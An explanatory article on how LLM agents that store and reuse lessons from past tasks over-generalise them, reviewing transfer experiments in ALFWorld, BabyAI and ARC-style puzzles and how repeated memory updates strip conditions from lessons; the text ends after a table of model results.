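# Over-generalisation of learned rules in LLM agents

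## How LLM agents store and reuse experience

AI agents that keep lessons from past tasks and apply them to new ones can over-generalise the rules they learn. This happens when an agent retrieves a lesson that was correct for an earlier task and follows it in a similar task that needs a different solution. The agent may then do worse than if it had kept no lessons.

An LLM agent is a program in which a large language model (LLM), a neural network that produces text, chooses the actions to take in an environment such as a web browser, a code repository or a simulated kitchen. *A Survey on the Optimization of Large Language Model-based Agents* (Du, Zhao and colleagues, 2025) distinguishes agents from tool-using models, which run a function when a prompt calls for it. The model inside an agent plans, selects its own tools and revises its plan over many steps.

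On its own, an LLM carries nothing over from one session to the next, so it tends to repeat its mistakes. Developers can retrain it, which changes its weights (the numerical parameters that training sets), or they can leave the weights alone and change the text that the model reads. An experience library works through the text. It is an external store of past attempts and lessons that the agent draws on without any change to the weights. Luo, Tian and colleagues (2026), in *From Storage to Experience*, a survey of agent memory, write a single step of such an agent as

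$$a_t \sim \pi_\theta(a_t \mid I, o_t, m_t)$$

The model produces each action from a fixed instruction, the current observation, and whatever text the agent has just retrieved from its library. Because the model's weights are also fixed, past tasks can influence the next action only through the retrieved text.

### The reuse loop

ALFWorld is a text-based simulation of household chores in which an agent moves between countertops, sinks and cupboards and handles objects by typing commands. In *When Continual Learning Moves to Memory*, Hu, Long and Wang (2026) ran agents through streams of ALFWorld tasks, such as "put some bowl on fridge", and published samples of what the agents stored.

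The loop begins when the agent attempts a task. For example, the agent reads the task, writes that it must first find a bowl, and goes to countertop 1, and the simulator returns the observation that a bowl is there. A typical episode lasts 20 to 50 turns. The complete record of actions and observations is called a trajectory, and an agent can store it unchanged.

The attempt is then judged a success or a failure. This is easy in ALFWorld, because the simulator registers whether the bowl has reached the fridge. Many real tasks offer no such signal, so the model has to criticise its own record and may miss the same error twice. Luo and colleagues describe feedback from the environment as the usual remedy, and some systems use other agents as reviewers. A success shows that the actions worked in one attempt at one task, but not which of them were necessary or what other tasks they would suit.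 The judgement also doesn't always determine what enters the library. Hu and colleagues include both successful and failed episodes, whereas *Large Language Model Agents Are Not Always Faithful Self-Evolvers* (2026) describes a common division in which agents keep raw records only of successes but draw condensed lessons from both successes and failures.

The agent then distils the trajectory by having a model read the whole record and write a few short lessons, or insights. The bowl episode produced three. The first is to look on countertops and tables before anywhere else, since portable objects usually lie there. The second is to visit the remaining places in order of likelihood instead of at random. The third reads, in part, "Once the object is picked up, navigate directly to the target receptacle".

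The three insights condense dozens of turns into advice that would make sense in any kitchen, but they leave out a condition that mattered in the original task. Going directly to the fridge was correct because the task did not require the bowl to be in any particular state.

Hu and colleagues store each record as a key, which the search function uses to find the record, and a value, which the model reads. In their simplest arrangement, the key is the original task instruction with the first observation, and the value is either the full trajectory or the bundle of about three insights. A finer arrangement stores each insight separately, under a key that the model writes in a field called "when_to_use". In BabyAI, a grid world of rooms and coloured doors where an agent carries out short instructions such as "open the purple door", one such key is "After entering an empty room with no objects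 or doors visible". The insight stored under it is to turn back at once, because the room is probably a dead end.

Such a key is an applicability condition, the part of an insight that specifies the tasks or moments in which an agent should or should not use it. Here the model wrote the condition after a single episode. AlphaOPT, a system that formulates optimisation problems, also revises its conditions using results from many tasks.

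When a new task arrives, the search function compares the task's text with the keys and returns the best matches. Hu and colleagues used BM25, a standard formula that scores texts by the words they share and gives rare words more weight. Their agents received either one bundle or the three best-matching separate insights, so the amount of advice was about the same either way. In one variant, the agent searched again every four steps so the advice could change as the task moved from finding an object to doing something with it.

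Finally, the program places the retrieved text in the model's context, the limited amount of text that the model reads before writing its next action. The basic loop does not separately check whether the advice fits. The agent acts, producing a new trajectory, and the library grows. Mistakes can accumulate too because, as Hu and colleagues note, what an agent retrieves affects its actions, and the outcome affects the insights it stores next.

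### What the systems keep

Four systems from 2023 and 2024 established the main approaches. Reflexion (Shinn et al., 2023) had an agent write a critique of a failed attempt and read it before trying again. Voyager (Guanzhi Wang et al., 2023) played the video game Minecraft and saved working programs in a growing library of skills. ExpeL (Zhao et al., 2024) compared successes with failures over a set of training tasks and wrote general insights to use on later tasks. Agent Workflow Memory (Zora Wang et al., 2024) extracted recurring routines from records of web browsing.

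In Reflexion, an agent uses its critique to retry the same task that produced it, so there is little need to record the limits of when the critique applies. But when an agent uses a lesson on other tasks, whether the lesson helps depends on those limits.

The field has since moved further towards general lessons. Luo and colleagues sort current systems by how much they process a trajectory. Some store it almost unchanged, some correct and condense each trajectory individually, and some compare many trajectories to find a common rule. This third approach became a coherent line of research only in the second half of 2025. It produces written rules, executable code, and skill libraries that agents keep refining. Some developers also train the lessons into the model's weights, and hybrid systems first collect lessons as text, then periodically train them into the weights.

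Consolidation is the step in which a model rewrites trajectories or older insights into new, more general insights. Luo and colleagues formally define it as turning a batch of trajectories whose similarity to one another exceeds a threshold into a set of "universally applicable rules" much shorter than the batch. The definition includes the length of the rules but not the range of tasks over which they hold. That range is hard to discover from a batch of similar trajectories, which may contain no case in which a rule fails. However, the survey also lists methods that compare successes with failures to mark where a strategy stops working.

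Many systems are also cruder than this scheme suggests. According to two surveys cited in *Trajectory-Informed Memory Generation for Self-Improving Agent Systems* (2026), most systems store raw or lightly processed text. *R^2-Mem* (2026) states that most methods treat a whole task as one reusable unit. An agent that retrieves such a unit for one useful step also receives all the other steps.

### Conditions that are too wide or too narrow

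Let *C* be the set of tasks that meet an insight's condition, and *A* the set of tasks on which following its advice leads towards a correct solution. Ideally the two sets are identical. Over-generalisation occurs on tasks in *C* but not in *A*, where the insight is applied and its advice is wrong. Under-generalisation occurs on tasks in *A* but not in *C*, because the condition excludes tasks on which the advice would have helped.

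The comparison below shows how well the third bowl insight, to carry the object directly to its destination, works on three tasks under three possible conditions.

| Condition attached to the insight | "Put a bowl on the fridge" | "Put a clean bowl on the fridge" | "Put a cup on the fridge" |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | Admitted, advice correct | Over-generalisation | Admitted, advice correct |
| The task mentions a bowl | Admitted, advice correct | Over-generalisation | Under-generalisation |
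| The object needs no treatment before placing | Admitted, advice correct | Correctly excluded | Admitted, advice correct |

Mentioning the bowl narrows the condition but makes the insight worse, because the insight no longer applies to the cup and still applies to the clean bowl. The condition therefore has to specify the feature on which the advice depends; making it narrower is not enough.

That feature is structural. A structural difference changes the steps, constraints or relations that a correct solution needs, while a surface difference changes only the wording or topic. "Put a bowl on the fridge" and "put a clean bowl on the fridge" differ by one word, but in the second task the agent must go to the sink and use a cleaning command after picking the bowl up and before putting it down. Replacing "bowl" with "cup" also changes one word but leaves the steps the same, so counting changed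 words can't distinguish structural differences from surface ones.

An insight with no written condition still has a *C*, which consists of every task for which the search function returns the insight. The matching formula therefore acts as the condition. Even a sound condition can go out of date. Luo and colleagues point out that a strategy may stop working as its environment changes, even though its text remains just as relevant to the query. *A* then shrinks while *C* stays the same.

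Over-generalisation is a fault in the insight, and it does not always make the agent fail. A capable agent may read the advice about going directly to the fridge and still wash the bowl first. To test whether stored experience harms performance, researchers compare the agent with a no-memory baseline, in which the same model and agent attempt the same tasks without that experience. If experience gained on other tasks lowers performance, the result is called negative transfer. Researchers can also compare one library with another. In ALFWorld, Hu and colleagues tested agents on tasks that add cleaning to plain placing tasks. Agents given raw trajectories from the plain placing tasks did worse than agents whose library came from the cleaning tasks alone, but better than the no-memory baseline.

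ALFWorld suits experiments of this kind because whole families of its tasks read almost alike but differ by a required step. BabyAI lets experimenters compare a family of tasks that mixes several kinds of instruction with one that only asks the agent to find an object. Experimenters can also use ScienceWorld, a text-based simulation of elementary-school science with tasks such as boiling a substance or testing whether a material conducts electricity, and ARC-AGI, a family of abstract reasoning benchmarks. ARC-AGI is best known for puzzles in which the solver infers a rule from a few pairs of coloured grids and applies it to a new grid.

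Over-generalisation was a problem before language models. Soar, a problem-solving architecture from the 1980s, turned the solution to each subproblem into an if-then rule that tested only the features of the situation that the solution had depended on. Laird, Newell and Rosenbloom (1986), in *Soar*, traced negative transfer to overly general rules that misdirected later searches. Soar could not edit a learned rule, so Laird (1988), in *Recovery from Incorrect Knowledge in Soar*, left the faulty rules in place and had the system correct the decisions they produced.

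## Why rules from easy tasks mislead on harder ones

Suppose an agent has practised on packing problems in which every item has a value and a weight, and the bag has a weight limit. From its successes it has stored the insight "choose items to maximise value under one capacity constraint". The next problem has three items and adds a volume limit, so the bag can hold a weight of up to 9 and a volume of up to 5.

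| Item | Value | Weight | Volume |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | 10 | 5 | 5 |
| B | 9 | 4 | 2 |
| C | 8 | 4 | 3 |

All three items together weigh 13, so the bag holds two at most. An agent that follows the learned rule compares the pairs by value and checks only their weight. It picks A and B, which are worth 19 and weigh exactly 9, but their volume is 7, so they don't fit. A and C have a volume of 8, so they don't fit either. The right answer is B and C, which are worth 17, weigh 8 and have a volume of 5.

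The phrase "one capacity constraint" accurately describes the problems the agent practised on. But the insight includes no instruction to set it aside when a problem has two limits, and the new problem looks like the old ones in most other ways.

More practice on the easy problems would not have exposed the gap. Compare the learned rule with a better one, "respect every limit that the problem states". When weight is the only limit, both rules pick the same items, so a success is equally likely under either. By Bayes' theorem, after *n* successes on such problems

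$$\frac{P(\text{one limit} \mid n \text{ successes})}{P(\text{every limit} \mid n \text{ successes})} = \frac{P(\text{one limit})}{P(\text{every limit})}$$

where each term is the probability that the named rule is the right one for packing problems in general. A hundred successes give good reason to trust both rules on one-limit problems, and no reason to prefer either on the rest.

A two-limit problem can distinguish the learned rule from the correct one only if the second limit excludes the learned rule's choice, and in many problems it doesn't. If the bag could hold a volume of 7, for example, A and B would fit and the learned rule would give the right answer. Removing a constraint only adds candidate answers, so the best choice under the weight limit alone is also the best under both limits whenever it meets the volume limit. An agent can therefore succeed on some harder problems before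 the rule fails.

*When Successful Memories Mislead Embodied Agents* (2026) similarly concludes from earlier work on agents that a memory can be useless even if it is relevant to the task and comes from a successful attempt. Rules like the one in the example also occur in practice. In *AlphaOPT*, Kong, Qu and colleagues (2025) describe a stored insight for selecting items under a single capacity. Their system later added an explicit exclusion to it for problems with several capacities.

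Models also mishandle constraints when they have no library, so a wrong answer to the packing problem would not by itself show that the stored rule was to blame. *OPT-Engine* (Chen, Cheng and colleagues, 2026) tested models on ten standard kinds of optimisation problem, including packing. When the models wrote a formulation for a solver, the constraints were the main bottleneck, and changes to the objective mattered less. To isolate the effect of stored experience, an experiment has to keep the model and the test tasks fixed and change only the library.

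### Testing both directions

Hu and colleagues did this with two pairs of task families, each with an easier and a harder member. In ALFWorld, the easier family is placing tasks ("put X in Y") and the harder one is cleaning tasks ("put a clean X in Y"). Without memory, the agent solved 95% of the placing tasks and 54% of the cleaning tasks. In BabyAI, the easier family mixes three kinds of instruction (go to an object, pick one up, open a door), while the harder one only has instructions to find an object. Without memory, the agent solved 70% of the easier tasks and 49% of the harder ones.

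"Easier" and "harder" refer only to these success rates. A cleaning task contains all the steps of a placing task plus one more, just as the two-limit packing problem contains the one-limit problem. The BabyAI families don't contain one another in this way.

In each run, the agent started with an empty library and worked through 200 training tasks from one family, retrieving and storing experience as it went. It then kept the library for 200 training tasks from the other family, and finally attempted 100 new test tasks. In the comparison run, the agent trained only on the 200 tasks from the family it was later tested on. The agent used Qwen-Plus throughout and received the single best-matching record before its first action. Hu and colleagues tested both raw trajectories and bundles of insights, with the families in both orders, and averaged two runs of each setup.

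The agent with experience of both families has therefore practised on as many tasks from the tested family as the comparison agent, plus 200 from the other family. If it does worse, the extra experience is the cause.

Let $S_T(X)$ be the success rate on the test tasks of family $T$ after training sequence $X$. Forward transfer measures how experience with an earlier family *A* changes success on a later family *B*:

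$$\mathrm{FWT}(A \to B) = S_B(A \to B) - S_B(B)$$

Backward transfer measures how later training on *B* changes success on the earlier family *A*:

$$\mathrm{BWT}(A \to B) = S_A(A \to B) - S_A(A)$$

Negative forward transfer means that old experience hinders new learning. Negative backward transfer is a form of forgetting, even though the agent has deleted nothing. The forward transfer results are below, with success rates in per cent and transfer in percentage points.

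| Training order | Stored as | Tested family only | Both families | Forward transfer |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ALFWorld, placing then cleaning | Raw trajectories | 80.5 | 71.0 | −9.5 |
| | Insights | 65.5 | 72.0 | +6.5 |
| BabyAI, mixed then finding | Raw trajectories | 53.5 | 46.0 | −7.5 |
| | Insights | 46.0 | 55.0 | +9.0 |
| ALFWorld, cleaning then placing | Raw trajectories | 92.0 | 91.5 | −0.5 |
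| | Insights | 97.0 | 94.5 | −2.5 |
| BabyAI, finding then mixed | Raw trajectories | 64.0 | 71.0 | +7.0 |
| | Insights | 65.5 | 73.0 | +7.5 |

Raw trajectories from the easier task family lowered success on the harder one in both environments. On ALFWorld, the agent still did much better than the 54% it achieved without memory, so the easy trajectories removed part of the library's benefit. On BabyAI, its success rate fell to 46%, slightly below the 49% without memory.

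During training on ALFWorld, the agent's cumulative success on cleaning tasks fell below the comparison agent's soon after the switch and stayed there for the rest of the 200 tasks, so the deficit was more than a brief adjustment to a new kind of task.

In one example, the agent had to put a clean bowl in the fridge and retrieved the record of a placing task that also involved a bowl. After finding the bowl on a dining table, it wrote that the table was a clean surface and that "it's reasonable to assume it's clean". It then put the unwashed bowl in the fridge and failed. The comparison agent washed the bowl first and succeeded.

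In the other episode, the task was to clean a cloth and put it in the bathtub. The agent with raw trajectories took a hand towel to the sink, looked for soap, put the towel in the sink and picked it up again, but never issued the cleaning command. The agent with insights had retrieved advice that the command works only at the cleaning station, and it issued the command there and succeeded. That advice presumably came from an earlier cleaning task, so the episode shows that the agent retrieved a useful record more than it shows that experience from placing tasks transferred.

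### What insights change

Hu and colleagues conclude that insights are safer to reuse across tasks than raw trajectories, because an insight doesn't prescribe a whole sequence of actions. Of the three bowl insights in the previous section, only the advice to go directly to the destination can mislead an agent on a cleaning task, whereas a raw record of the same episode gives a full sequence of actions with no washing step.

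The contrast between −9.5 and +6.5 on ALFWorld nevertheless overstates the advantage of insights, because each figure is measured against a different comparison run. With cleaning experience alone, agents solved 80.5% of cleaning tasks using raw trajectories and 65.5% using insights. Adding placing experience brought these rates to 71% and 72%, so raw trajectories lost a large advantage but did not end up clearly worse than insights.

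The evidence for insights is stronger in BabyAI, where the agents with both families reached 55% with insights and 46% with raw trajectories, although raw trajectories had done better in the comparison runs. Testing the two formats on the harder family alone would have favoured raw trajectories in both environments.

### Which tasks suffer

An average over 100 tasks can hide large movements in opposite directions. Hu and colleagues therefore split each test set into the tasks that the no-memory baseline solved and the tasks that it failed. Let $R$ be the success rate of an agent with memory on the baseline-solved tasks, and $N$ its success rate on the baseline-failed tasks. Experience with the earlier family changes them by

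$$\Delta R = R_B(A \to B) - R_B(B), \qquad \Delta N = N_B(A \to B) - N_B(B)$$

If the baseline solved a share $p$ of the test tasks, overall success is $pR + (1-p)N$. Subtracting the comparison run from the run with both families gives

$$\mathrm{FWT}(A \to B) = p\,\Delta R + (1-p)\,\Delta N$$

For cleaning tasks $p$ is 0.54. With raw trajectories, success rose by 4.6 points on the baseline-solved tasks and fell by 26.1 points on the baseline-failed ones:

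$$0.54 \times 4.6 + 0.46 \times (-26.1) = 2.5 - 12.0 = -9.5$$

On average, the agent solved between two and three more of the 54 tasks it could already do alone, and 12 fewer of the 46 it could not do alone. The other easy-to-hard runs show the same pattern.

| Easy-to-hard run | Change on baseline-solved tasks | Change on baseline-failed tasks | Forward transfer |
|---|---|---|---|
| ALFWorld, raw trajectories | +4.6 | −26.1 | −9.5 |
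| ALFWorld, insights | +9.3 | +3.3 | +6.5 |
| BabyAI, raw trajectories | −2.0 | −12.7 | −7.5 |
| BabyAI, insights | +8.2 | +9.8 | +9.0 |

The no-memory baseline scores zero by definition on the tasks it failed, so no library can push the agent below the baseline there. The fall of 26.1 points measures the help that the agent would have had from cleaning experience alone but did not get. The agent still got some help, because it solved 71 cleaning tasks and the baseline had solved at most 54 of them. It could do the other 17 or more only with a library.

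The harm falls on harder tasks because the agent depends most on retrieved records there. A model that already knows it must wash the bowl will usually do so whatever record it reads, but one that would have skipped the washing needs a record that includes that step, and a placing record does not. Because the agent received only one record, a top-ranked placing record also kept out any cleaning record that would have helped. Similarly, in the packing problem, an agent that would have checked the volume anyway loses little by reading the one-limit rule, but an agent that needed a reminder to check it gets a rule that leaves it out.

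### Why the opposite direction is safer

Experience from the harder task family hurt performance on the easier one much less. On ALFWorld, forward transfer from cleaning to placing was −0.5 points with raw trajectories and −2.5 with insights. On BabyAI, it was +7.0 and +7.5, respectively.

Hu and colleagues suggest that a procedure from a harder task tends to contain what the easier task needs. Any plan that completes a cleaning task also completes the matching placing task, but a plan for the placing task may leave out the cleaning. If an agent only has to put a bowl on the fridge and washes it first, it wastes a few moves but still completes the task. For BabyAI, the researchers offer a looser explanation, that practice in searching rooms also helps an agent that has to reach a door or pick something up.

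The ALFWorld figures are weak evidence for this, because the agent solved 95% of placing tasks without memory and so had little to gain from any library.

The argument also relies on how ALFWorld defines success. The simulator checks only the final state, so extra steps don't affect success unless the agent runs out of moves. In an optimisation problem, however, an extra constraint can change the answer. Suppose an agent has learned from two-limit problems to keep the volume at 5 or below, and applies this to a problem that limits only weight. It will choose B and C, a feasible answer worth 17, even though A and B are also allowed and are worth 19. The safer lesson from the hard problems is to respect whatever limits the problem states, since this is the same as the one-limit rule when there is only one limit.

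Backward transfer, the effect of later tasks on success at earlier ones, also tests the asymmetry. Adding 200 of the easier placing tasks to a library of cleaning tasks lowered success on cleaning by 5.5 points with raw trajectories and by 3.5 with insights. In BabyAI, adding the easier family last lowered success on the harder one by 4.0 points with raw trajectories but raised it by 3.5 with insights. When the harder family came last, success on the easier one changed by between −1.0 and +3.0 points. Raw trajectories from easy tasks therefore lowered success on the harder family whether they were added before or after the harder tasks.

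The backward results also weaken the case for insights on ALFWorld. When the placing tasks came last, insights protected the hardest tasks only slightly better than raw trajectories did. Success on the cleaning tasks that the baseline had solved rose by 2.9 points with raw trajectories and 4.6 with insights. Given the overall losses, the weighted sum implies that success on the tasks the baseline had failed fell by about 15 points with raw trajectories and 13 with insights.

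### How far the result extends

Hu and colleagues tested a single model on one pair of task families per environment, with two runs per condition and one keyword-based search function. If the 200 test attempts behind each success rate were independent, the standard error of the −9.5-point effect would be roughly 4 points. Differences between the libraries from the two runs add to the uncertainty. The drop of 26.1 points on baseline-failed tasks is too large to be explained by chance in the test attempts alone, but the small ALFWorld effects from hard to easy could easily be zero. The gain from insights is also fragile. Forward transfer from placing to cleaning fell from +6.5 to −2.0 when Hu and colleagues stored each insight separately instead of in bundles.

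Other experiments find that easy experience helps on hard tasks. Ferraz, Deffayet and colleagues (2026), in *Retrieval-Augmented LLM Agents*, divided the ALFWorld task types into an easy group, which includes placing and cleaning, and a hard group, in which the agent must heat an object, cool one or place two. They filled the library with trajectories from a scripted expert. Ministral 3-8B, a small open model, solved none of the hard tasks without retrieval. With two retrieved trajectories from easy tasks it solved 11.5%, and with two from hard tasks 47%. Ferraz and colleagues attribute the gain from easy trajectories partly to what they show about the format of commands and about subtasks that recur in the hard group. (Training the model to use retrieved trajectories raised its success on hard tasks much further.)

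*Agentic Episodic Control* (2025) reports the same ordering in a text version of BabyAI. The success rate on picking up objects was 0.30. It rose to 0.39 with memory from tasks that only required walking to objects, and to 0.52 with memory from the pick-up tasks themselves.

These results are compatible with those of Hu and colleagues on ALFWorld, where the agent also did better with a library of experience from placing tasks than with no library. The studies make different comparisons. Experience from easy tasks can be better than none and still do harm when it displaces experience that suits the task better.

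Memory from easy tasks does not always improve on having no memory. Llama 3.1 8B solved 3.3% of the hard ALFWorld tasks without memory and 1.6% with two easy trajectories, a difference of one task out of 61. On the hard ScienceWorld tasks, its success rate fell from 9.4% to 4.7% with two easy trajectories and to zero with four.

*Evo-Memory* (Wei, Sachdeva et al., 2025) varied the order of tasks. On ALFWorld, its two strongest agents with memory reached success rates of 0.77 and 0.91 when tasks ran from easy to hard, compared with 0.50 for the baseline. In the reverse order, they reached 0.87 and 0.94. This fits the idea that experience from hard tasks transfers better, but the scores seem to cover the whole sequence, so they don't show how the agents did on the hard tasks alone.

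In a comparison closer to the Hu experiment, Ferraz and colleagues tested a library of hard-task trajectories with and without easy ones added. Adding them made almost no difference for Ministral 3-8B, which solved 48.1% of hard ALFWorld tasks with the easy trajectories and 47.0% without. The smaller Qwen 2.5-3B solved 14.8% with them and 21.3% without. Llama 3.1 8B solved 13.1% with them and 24.6% without when it received a single trajectory, but when it received two, it did slightly better with the mixed library.

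So experience from easy tasks does not always crowd out experience from hard ones. Several differences between the two studies could account for the milder result. Ferraz and colleagues searched by meaning instead of by shared words, used a library that came from an expert and did not grow with the agent's own mistakes, and gave the agent more than one trajectory in most of their tests. The Llama results fit the last explanation, since a second trajectory may show the agent the step missing from the first.

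## How lessons lose their conditions when they are rewritten

Hu and colleagues had a model write each insight once, after a single episode, with no later revision. In many other systems, a model updates the current lessons after every task or small batch of tasks, using the newest trajectories. Zhang, Lin and colleagues (2026) found in *Useful Memories Become Faulty When Continuously Updated by LLMs* that this repeated consolidation can remove the conditions that made the lessons correct.

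One study tested Agent Workflow Memory, CLIN, Dynamic Cheatsheet and ACE. CLIN writes rules in fixed forms such as "X may be necessary to Y", Dynamic Cheatsheet keeps one document that a model rewrites after each trajectory, and ACE keeps a list of short bullet points. Lessons typically helped at first, then got worse as the updates continued. On WebShop, a simulated online shop, an agent using Agent Workflow Memory scored 0.64 with lessons from 8 examples but 0.20 with lessons from 128. An agent with no memory also scored 0.20.

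The agents generally read their entire memory before acting. No search function selected the lessons relevant to the task, so only a lesson's wording could limit its use.

### Failing problems the model had solved

The clearest experiment uses ARC-AGI Stream, a set of grid puzzles that Zhang and colleagues generated by program. The model answers each puzzle with a Python function that turns the input grid into the output grid. Each puzzle's hidden rule selects certain objects, such as the largest one, those of a certain colour or those inside a frame, and then applies an operation to them, such as recolouring or mirroring. There are seven operations and six ways of selecting objects, and each way of selecting defines a family of puzzles. Puzzles from different families can look alike but need different programs. Because the researchers know each puzzle's family, they can see when a model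 wrongly merges lessons from different families.

They took 19 puzzles that OpenAI's GPT-5.4 had solved without memory. The model then went through the same puzzles one at a time, with a correct solution for each, and updated its lessons after every puzzle. After ten rounds it solved 10 of the 19, or 52.6%. When it wrote its lessons from all 19 solutions at once, it stayed at or near 100%, even after 50 rounds of refreshing them. Both versions used the same correct solutions, so bad data can't explain the difference. (The paper's abstract gives 54% as the share of problems that the model failed, but in the results that is roughly the share it solved.)

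The gap was smaller over ten repetitions. The model solved 70.0% of the puzzles when its lessons were written from all of them at once and 55.8% when the lessons were updated puzzle by puzzle. The standard deviation between runs was 7 to 8 points. Zhang and colleagues also widened the test to the 33 puzzles that the model solved at least half the time without memory.

| Memory | Average success | Puzzles solved at least once in ten runs |
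|---|---|---|
| None | 58.5% | 33 of 33 |
| Lessons after 1 round | 55.1% | 22 of 33 |
| Lessons after 10 rounds | 38.5% | 20 of 33 |

The set included only puzzles that the model did well on without memory, which favours the no-memory baseline. The average of 58.5% also suggests that the model could not reliably solve all of the original 19. This bias does not affect the decline from round 1 to round 10, because both figures were measured after the puzzles were selected.

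After one round the average had barely changed, at 55.1%, but the model never solved 11 of the 33 puzzles. Its average on the other 22 was therefore about 83% (55.1 × 33 / 22). Without memory, it had solved each of the 11 at least half the time, so it had averaged at most 63% on the other 22. The lessons therefore made the model better at the puzzles they fitted and unable to solve the rest, which is what over-generalisation would produce.

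### Three ways to spoil a lesson

A model has to decide which experiences belong together before it can write a general lesson. In one entry, GPT-5.4 mixed rules from three families of puzzles. It wrote the entry after a puzzle whose rule is to keep the objects inside a frame and delete everything else. The entry adds a search outside the frame for an object of the same shape, which is a step from a second family. It then adds an instruction from a third family, to "mark the center cell of the interior object's bounding box" in that object's colour. No family combines these steps in this way.

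In another run, GPT-5.4 went through 19 puzzles from all six families ten times and ended up with a single memory entry. The entry's procedure is to take the largest object as a frame, erase the frame and everything outside it, and hollow out whatever remains. The model then attempted a new puzzle that only required erasing the objects of one colour. Without memory, its program passed all ten test grids. With the entry, the model treated the coloured object as a frame and followed the rest of the procedure, and its program passed none.

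The model's instructions may be partly responsible. In the paper's appendix, the same entry appears in a prompt that requires the model to pick one of the stored strategies. If that requirement applied here, the model could not reject the only strategy it had. Zhang and colleagues also recovered part of the loss from repeated updates with a prompt that told the model to work out the rule from the examples first and to treat stored strategies as tentative hints. This raised success from 47.9% to 66.3%.

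GPT-5.4 could tell the six puzzle families apart when it had enough time. It eventually kept raw examples from all six when it could choose what to store, although this took 568 puzzles. When it had to write lessons after every eight puzzles, it often merged different families.

Rewriting can also strip the condition from a lesson. According to one ScienceWorld entry, a lighter, a fire or an oven "MAY BE NECESSARY to change the state of a food or substance". This is reasonable for boiling and melting but not for freezing, which was also a task in the experiment. A similar entry in another set of ScienceWorld lessons still has a condition, which is to use a lighter or oven when the stove is broken. Without that condition, the lesson covers every change of state but still helps only on the same tasks.

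The researchers' instructions matter here too, because they asked the model to record preconditions but also to prefer lessons that generalise, and to keep a lesson narrow only when the evidence strongly suggested it. CLIN's sentence forms have no separate place for exceptions.

In one run of ExpeL on ALFWorld, an insight lost its condition in stages. It began as advice for tasks phrased as "examine/look at X with/by/using Y". After 80 updates it had become advice to take the simplest action that advances the current subgoal, and by 200 updates it was general enough to fit any task. The insight had 99 votes in ExpeL's count, many of them cast for earlier versions with different content.

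In another ALFWorld run, GPT-5.4 wrote ten lessons from 768 successful trajectories, and the much smaller GPT-5-nano then updated them 200 times. After 20 updates, the advice about desk lamps was still limited to tasks in which the agent must examine something under a light. After 200 updates, 21 of the 38 lessons included an instruction to always light the target with the desk lamp, although only 8 of the 48 test tasks involve one. An agent based on Qwen3.5-27B completed 22 tasks with these lessons, down from 41, compared with 19 without memory. GPT-5-nano's weakness may be partly responsible.

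Zhang, in *Useful memories become faulty when continuously updated by LLMs*, a web page that accompanies the paper, attributes the drift to the way language models write. Each version of a lesson is new text that the model generates from the previous version. Specific details are the hardest part to predict, so they are the most likely to drop out. Suppose that each update loses a given condition with probability $\varepsilon$ and that nothing restores it afterwards. The probability that the condition survives $n$ updates is then

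$$(1-\varepsilon)^n$$

With a 1% risk per update, a condition has a 13% chance of surviving 200 updates.

Lessons may lose more of their conditions when they are rewritten to cover several tasks. Zhang and colleagues ran an agent through 15 ScienceWorld tasks in sequence. In one version, the model wrote lessons only from the current task, and in the other it revised a joint set of lessons from all the tasks so far. The agent scored 203 points lower with the joint set, presumably in total over the whole sequence, or about 14 points per task. According to a model used as a judge, over-general entries built up about five times as fast in the joint set, and worthless ones about 20 times as fast. The joint set was also revised more often, so the experiment doesn't separate the effect of mixing tasks from the effect of extra revisions.

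A narrow stream of tasks causes a different failure, overfitting. A model repeatedly given puzzles from one family kept solving exact repeats but failed on simple variations. In one such run, GPT-5-mini rewrote a lesson 50 times from a single puzzle about recolouring the largest object. The first version mentions "max size" as an example of what to compute, but the last refers only to "a derived per-object numeric attribute", so a reader can no longer tell that size matters.

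The web page presents this entry as overfitting, although its wording became vaguer rather than more specific. An entry from ScienceWorld is a clearer example of a lesson tied to its source. It advises the agent to test "unknown substance B" in a circuit before sorting it, but the same procedure works for any unknown substance. This under-generalisation limits where the agent can use a good lesson, but doesn't necessarily mislead it.

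Most of these examples show a bad entry alongside a bad result, without proving that one caused the other. Zhang and colleagues tested the effect of a single entry on WebShop by deleting only that entry. It was one of eight stored workflows, an instruction to keep turning to the next page of results until a suitable item appeared, with no criterion for "suitable". After the deletion, the number of fully correct purchases rose from 7 to 14 out of 50 with GPT-5.4-mini and from 18 to 23 with GPT-5-mini, and page turns fell by more than half with both models. Each figure comes from a single run.

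### Which part of an update does the damage

When a model updates its lessons, it may lose information as it first turns a record into a lesson, let faulty old lessons influence new ones, or spoil old lessons by editing them. To separate these effects, Zhang and colleagues gave GPT-5.4 the same puzzles in the same order and restricted what it could see and change. It updated its lessons after every puzzle, and the results below were taken after 400 puzzles.

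| What the model could do at each update | Success |
|---|---|
| Add, delete and edit lessons | 43.2% |
| See the old lessons, but only add new ones | 50.0% |
| Add and delete lessons, but not edit them | 64.0% |
| Add lessons without seeing the old ones | 70.0% |
| Write no lessons and keep the raw records | 76.6% |

Without any memory the model solved 38.6%, so the usual kind of update left little of the benefit.

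Banning edits while still letting the model add and delete lessons raised its success rate by 20.8 points, from 43.2% to 64.0%. When the model could only add lessons, hiding the old ones from it raised success by 20.0 points, from 50.0% to 70.0%. These gains are practically equal, although Zhang and colleagues call editing the most damaging step. Deletion helped, as the model did 14 points better when it could add and delete lessons than when it could only add them.

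The remaining gap of 6.6 points, between 70.0% for lessons written once and 76.6% for raw records, comes from writing the lesson in the first place. This effect may be smaller than it looks, because the raw records in the table contain solutions as code, and raw records in natural language scored only 70.4%. The three restricted versions also appear to have been run once each on 50 puzzles, which implies a standard error of 6 or 7 points.

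The old lessons did less harm when updates were rarer. After 200 puzzles, with eight puzzles per update, the model scored 58% when it saw the old lessons and 56% when it did not. Without seeing them, it also could not avoid duplicating them, and eventually the lessons no longer fitted in its context. Larger batches helped the usual method, which reached 59.0% with 32 puzzles per update.

The damage therefore depends on what the model can see when it revises its lessons, as well as on the number of revisions. In the 19-puzzle experiment, 50 rounds of refreshing did little harm when the model could see all the solutions. A model with the full evidence can notice that a lesson fails on some of its cases and restore the missing condition, but it can't check lessons this way when it sees only one new puzzle and a page of old lessons.

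Prompt length doesn't explain the decline either. Adding unrelated puzzles until the prompt reached about 790,000 tokens (word fragments) lowered accuracy by less than 4 points.

### When agents manage their own memory

Zhang and colleagues tested whether stronger models with more freedom might avoid these mistakes. They ran four models inside OpenCode, a general-purpose coding agent, and gave them full control to inspect, revise and delete their memory. Each model used its maximum reasoning budget.

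| Model | No memory | Best result | After 400 updates |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.5 | 78% | 80% | 68% |
| Claude Sonnet 5 | 40% | 58% | 48% |
| GLM 5.2 | 22% | 44% | 22% |
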